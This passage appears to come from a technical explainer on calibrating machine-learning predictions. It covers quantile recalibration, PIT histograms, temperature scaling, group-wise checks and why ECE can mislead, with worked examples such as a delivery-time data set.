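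$$P\left(Y \le F_X^{-1}(p)\right) = p$$

If a model is calibrated, 90% of outcomes should fall below their predicted 90% quantiles. To correct a model that fails this test, the developer finds the fraction of calibration outcomes below each predicted quantile and relabels the quantile with that fraction. If only 80 of 100 outcomes fall below their predicted 95% quantiles, the developer relabels the 95% quantile as the 80% quantile.

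Levi and colleagues showed that a model can pass this check with random uncertainties. They generated 50,000 examples with inputs $x$ between 0.1 and 1 and Gaussian outcomes with mean $x$ and standard deviation $x$. They trained a small network to predict the outcomes but drew each predicted standard deviation at random between 1 and 10. After they relabelled the quantiles using 6,000 separate examples, the predicted and observed shares matched almost perfectly. The same happened with their object detector when the branch that predicts uncertainty had random, untrained weights.

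On the data used to fit it, the correction always gives every quantile the right share of outcomes. The share of outcomes below a predicted quantile can only rise as the quantile rises, so an increasing curve can fit the observed shares exactly and be used to relabel the quantiles. Kuleshov and colleagues advise running the check on separate data, but random spreads still pass, because new cases from the same source have the same shares apart from sampling noise.

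Levi and colleagues give an exact example of a model that passes the quantile check without any correction. Every outcome $y$ comes from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. For each case, the model independently draws a number $z$ from the same Gaussian and predicts a Cauchy distribution (a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails) with centre 0 and scale $|z|$. The ratio $y/|z|$ follows a standard Cauchy distribution, so exactly the right share of outcomes falls below every predicted quantile.

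The 50% interval shows why. For this Cauchy distribution, it runs from $-|z|$ to $|z|$. Since $y$ and $z$ come from the same Gaussian, $|y|$ is smaller than $|z|$ half of the time, so the interval contains the outcome $y$ half of the time overall. But it contains the outcome only 8% of the time when $|z|$ is 0.1, and 95% of the time when $|z|$ is 2.

Kuleshov and colleagues note that a forecast that ignores the input and always gives the overall distribution of outcomes can also pass. They therefore recommend also reporting sharpness, the average predicted variance. Levi and colleagues suggest reporting how much the predicted standard deviations vary, measured as their standard deviation divided by their mean. Neither number shows whether the variation is meaningful. The random spreads have a ratio of 0.47, higher than the trained detector's 0.26 to 0.40.

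### The reliability diagram after scaling

For a classifier, the simplest test is to fit the temperature, apply it to separate test data and draw the reliability diagram again. If the model had only a scale error, the points will lie on the diagonal, apart from sampling noise. A structural error can leave some points above the diagonal and others below it, because fitting one temperature balances one group's overconfidence against another's underconfidence.

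Berta and colleagues divide the average gap into overconfidence and underconfidence. In the earlier example with two groups of yes-or-no questions, the ECE after scaling is 8.6%, of which 3.1 points come from overconfidence in group A and 5.5 from underconfidence in group B. Raising the temperature would reduce the overconfidence in group A but increase the underconfidence in group B.

A reliability diagram that shows good calibration doesn't rule out structural error. Overconfidence on some inputs cancels underconfidence on others if both occur at the same confidence level, and the usual diagram covers only the top class.

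### The probability integral transform

For a regression model, the analyst can find where each outcome falls within its predictive distribution. The probability integral transform (PIT) is the predicted probability of a value no larger than the actual outcome:

$$u_i = F_i(y_i)$$

An outcome at the predicted median has a probability integral transform (PIT) value of 0.5, and one at the predicted 95% quantile has a PIT value of 0.95. If the model is calibrated, the histogram of PIT values is flat between 0 and 1. Weather forecasters use a similar histogram of the observation's rank among the ensemble members.

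Predicted distributions that are too narrow (under-dispersed) give a U-shaped histogram, because too many outcomes fall in their tails. If Gaussian errors are twice as large as predicted, each outer tenth of the histogram contains 26% of the outcomes and each of the two middle tenths about 5%. Doubling every predicted standard deviation makes the histogram flat. If a slope, a skew or a hump remains after scaling, the predicted distributions have the wrong mean or shape, or are too wide for some cases and too narrow for others.

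A U shape can also come from wrong means. Suppose a model predicts the right spread, but its mean is 1.5 standard deviations too high in winter and equally too low in summer. The lowest and highest tenths of the histogram then each contain 29% of the outcomes. Multiplying the predicted spread by 1.8 would bring both close to 10%, although the fault is in the means. Separate histograms for the two seasons would reveal the fault because they slope in opposite directions.

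A histogram is flat exactly when the forecasts pass the interval check, so forecasts with random spreads can also produce a flat histogram. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) therefore recommends making predictive distributions as narrow as possible while keeping them calibrated.

Widmann and colleagues developed a stricter test, which compares each actual outcome with outcomes simulated from the model's prediction for that case. In a calibrated model, real and simulated outcomes are related to the predictions in the same way. This match fails if the predicted spreads are random, because only the simulated outcomes scatter more widely when the predicted spread is large. In one example, the quantiles of a straight-line regression looked nearly calibrated on 50 validation points, but the test rejected calibration at the 5% level.

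The measure behind this test may be less useful for tracking improvement. Gruber and Buettner (2022), in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, applied it to a model of building prices at different stages of training. The measure's values were erratic, and correcting the predicted variances hardly changed them.

### Error against spread, and error within groups

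Sorting cases into bins by predicted standard deviation, as Levi and colleagues did with their detector, shows whether the predicted spreads are random. On a graph of error against predicted spread, a pure scale error gives a straight line through the origin. A horizontal line means the predicted spread contains no information about the size of the errors, and a line that meets the vertical axis above zero suggests a constant source of error that the model has missed.

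In Levi and colleagues' experiment, the errors have a root mean square of about 0.61 whether the predicted standard deviation is 1 or 10, provided the means are accurate. Multiplying the predicted standard deviations by 0.19, the best scaling factor, makes the reduced chi-square exactly 1. But the scaled standard deviations still range from 0.19 to 1.9, even though the typical error is about 0.61 throughout.

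Errors can cancel in a similar way in real data. *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics* (2023) examined predictions for several materials after calibration. For a data set on perovskites, a family of crystals, one model's spreads were too wide in some ranges and too narrow in others, and these errors partly cancelled in the average.

Binning by predicted spread misses errors that depend on other properties of the input. *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) describes predictions that are well calibrated on average and acceptably calibrated at each level of predicted uncertainty, but poorly calibrated across different kinds of input. Calculating the reduced chi-square within groups, such as hospitals, seasons or ranges of the predicted mean, can reveal these errors. If the error is purely one of scale, every group has the same value before scaling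 and a value of 1 afterwards, apart from sampling noise. Larger differences between groups mean that one scaling factor is not enough.

### Separate temperatures with confidence intervals

The same comparison works for classifiers if the analyst fits a temperature to each group. In the two-group example, the correct temperatures are 2.24 for group A and 1 for group B. With 200 questions per group, typical 95% confidence intervals are 1.8 to 2.9 and 0.8 to 1.3, so the difference is clear.

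With only 50 questions per group, the intervals widen to 1.5–4.1 and 0.7–1.7. They overlap, but that does not show that the temperatures are equal. The inverse temperatures differ by 0.55, with a 95% interval of about 0.09 to 1.02, which excludes zero. The analyst should therefore calculate an interval for the difference itself, for example with a bootstrap.

The analyst should choose the groups before looking at the errors. With 20 groups and a 5% threshold for each, about one group will seem to need a different temperature by chance.

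### Richer calibrators and retrained models

A developer who doesn't know which groups to compare can use a more flexible calibrator to detect the remaining error. The developer fits a single temperature and the flexible calibrator on the same calibration data, then compares their log loss on test data. If the error was purely one of scale, the temperature already corrects it, and the flexible calibrator may do slightly worse because of overfitting. A clearly lower log loss for the flexible calibrator means that the single temperature did not remove all the calibration loss.

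The choice of richer calibrator matters. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of calibration methods in nearly 2,000 experiments and scored each by its win rate, the share of rival methods it beat on the Brier score. On image classifiers with more than two classes, penalized matrix scaling had a win rate close to 95%. Matrix scaling without a penalty barely improved on a single temperature, so a developer who tried only that version could wrongly conclude that no structural error remained.

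Recalibration, however flexible, uses only the model's predictions, so it cannot remove refinement loss. To find that loss, the developer has to compare the model with one that has different training or inputs, as Regier did in comparing cross-fitting with a single spread factor. Calibrating both models as well as possible first keeps a difference in calibration from being mistaken for a difference in refinement. If the second model is no better, the remaining loss may be irreducible, or the second model may have missed the same information.

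### Two groups that cancel

Some of these tests miss the error in the following invented data set. A model predicts delivery times for 2,000 trips, half in a city and half in the countryside. In each group, the predicted standard deviation is 5 minutes for half of the trips and 10 minutes for the other half. The errors are Gaussian with mean zero, but their actual standard deviation is 0.6 times the predicted value in the city and 1.28 times in the countryside.

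The reduced chi-square is 0.36 in the city and 1.64 in the countryside, which average 1. The best single spread factor is therefore 1, which leaves the predicted spreads unchanged.

| Test | Expected if no error remains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes inside the 90% intervals | 90% | 89.7% |
| Root mean square error in the two spread bins | 5 and 10 | 5 and 10 |
| Outcomes in the middle fifth of the PIT histogram | 20% | 24.2% |
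| Reduced chi-square, city and countryside | 1 and 1 | 0.36 and 1.64 |
| Spread factor, city | 1 | 0.60 (0.57 to 0.63) |
| Spread factor, countryside | 1 | 1.28 (1.22 to 1.34) |

Overall, the 90% intervals look almost perfect, but they contain 99.4% of the outcomes in the city and 80.1% in the countryside. Sorting by predicted spread doesn't reveal this difference because both groups have the same mixture of spreads. The PIT histogram has a hump in the middle, which shows that something is wrong, but only the group results identify the cause.

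The log loss shows how much each kind of correction could gain:

| Model | Log loss per trip |
|---|---|
| Original, with or without one spread factor | 3.375 |
| Best correction that sees only the predicted curve | 3.350 |
| A separate spread factor for each group | 3.243 |
| Retrained model with smaller errors in the countryside | 3.008 |

The second row assumes that a trip's group cannot be inferred from its prediction. A flexible calibrator can then improve the shape of the curves, but it cannot treat the two groups differently. The last row assumes that better road data reduce the countryside errors to 4 and 8 minutes and that the new model predicts the right spread in both groups. Most of the possible improvement therefore comes from more accurate predicted means, and someone who only recalibrated the original model would not see it.

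### Why ECE is a poor judge

Ananya Kumar and colleagues showed in 2019 that, with unlimited data, the binned error is never larger than the true error. So when ECE is too high on average, the cause is the chance gaps in small bins described earlier. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that this upward bias becomes negligible if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of examples. It also notes that binning is still the most widely used approach.

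The upward bias in measured ECE is larger for well-calibrated models, so it makes temperature scaling look less effective than it is. Suppose a classifier is right 80% of the time, with confidences close to 0.90 before scaling and 0.80 afterwards. The true improvement is 10 percentage points. If the analyst uses 15 equally filled bins and 500 test examples, the expected ECE falls from about 10.5% to 5.6%, an apparent improvement of 4.9 points. With 10,000 examples, it falls from 10.0% to 1.2%.

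Gruber and Buettner found that, for real image classifiers evaluated on small test sets, common calibration measures sometimes suggested that recalibration had made a model worse when it had helped. They recommend comparing a proper score before and after scaling instead. Temperature scaling leaves the refinement loss unchanged, so any change in the expected score is a change in calibration loss.

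ECE can also favour the wrong method. In *CalArena*, methods that sort predictions into bins ranked well on ECE but often worsened the Brier score. Berta and colleagues therefore rank methods by how much they improve the Brier score and report ECE only as an additional diagnostic.

A low ECE is even less informative when the models themselves differ. Feng, Qian and Tang (2025), in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, compare two forecasters in a place where it rains on half of all days. One always gives a 50% chance and is perfectly calibrated. The other correctly gives 0% or 100% on 99% of days, and on the rest gives 49% when the true chance is 51%, or 51% when it is 49%. The second forecaster is slightly miscalibrated, but its log loss is 0.007, compared with 0.693 for the first, and its forecasts are at least as useful for every decision.

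One way to estimate the remaining calibration error is to measure how much a fitted calibrator reduces a proper score's loss on new data. If the calibrator is poor, this estimate is too low on average, because the calibrator achieves only part of the possible reduction.

Berta and colleagues measured this shortfall on classifiers with more than two classes, using artificial labels for which they knew the true calibration error. For the squared error that corresponds to the Brier score, temperature scaling and penalized matrix scaling typically recovered only 4–14% of the true value. Their own calibrator, which starts from a temperature and adds a correction built from decision trees, recovered 30%. Recovery was much higher for absolute errors, at 71–72% with the tree-based calibrator, because estimating them requires only the direction of each error, not its size. An estimate near zero can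 therefore mean either good calibration or a weak calibrator, so analysts should report which calibrator they used.

### Comparing a new method with a scaled baseline

Researchers often present a new training method as a remedy for overconfidence. A fair comparison should report results for both the existing model and the new one, before and after scaling. If scaling removes most of the new method's advantage, as it did for label smoothing, the method mainly changed the scale.

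The report should give the fitted temperature or spread factor and confirm that the search converged. One line of code can check that the actual and expected log loss match on the calibration set, and this check would have exposed the early software fault described above.

Both methods should have the same total number of labelled examples. If the new method needs no calibration set, it can train on the examples that the baseline reserves for calibration, and the researchers should report how they divided the data.

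The main result should be a proper score on test data that neither method used, together with accuracy or mean squared error. A bootstrap that resamples the same test cases for both methods gives a confidence interval for the difference between them. When cases come in clusters, such as several scans from one patient, the bootstrap should resample whole clusters. Any ECE should be reported with the number of bins and the size of the test set.

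For regression, researchers should also report the reduced chi-square of the unscaled baseline. If the predictions are Gaussian, readers can use it to calculate the most that rescaling by a single factor could have improved the baseline, and compare that with the new method's improvement. Results for groups chosen in advance, and for the baseline with a well-regularized, more flexible calibrator, show whether the rest of the improvement required a new model.
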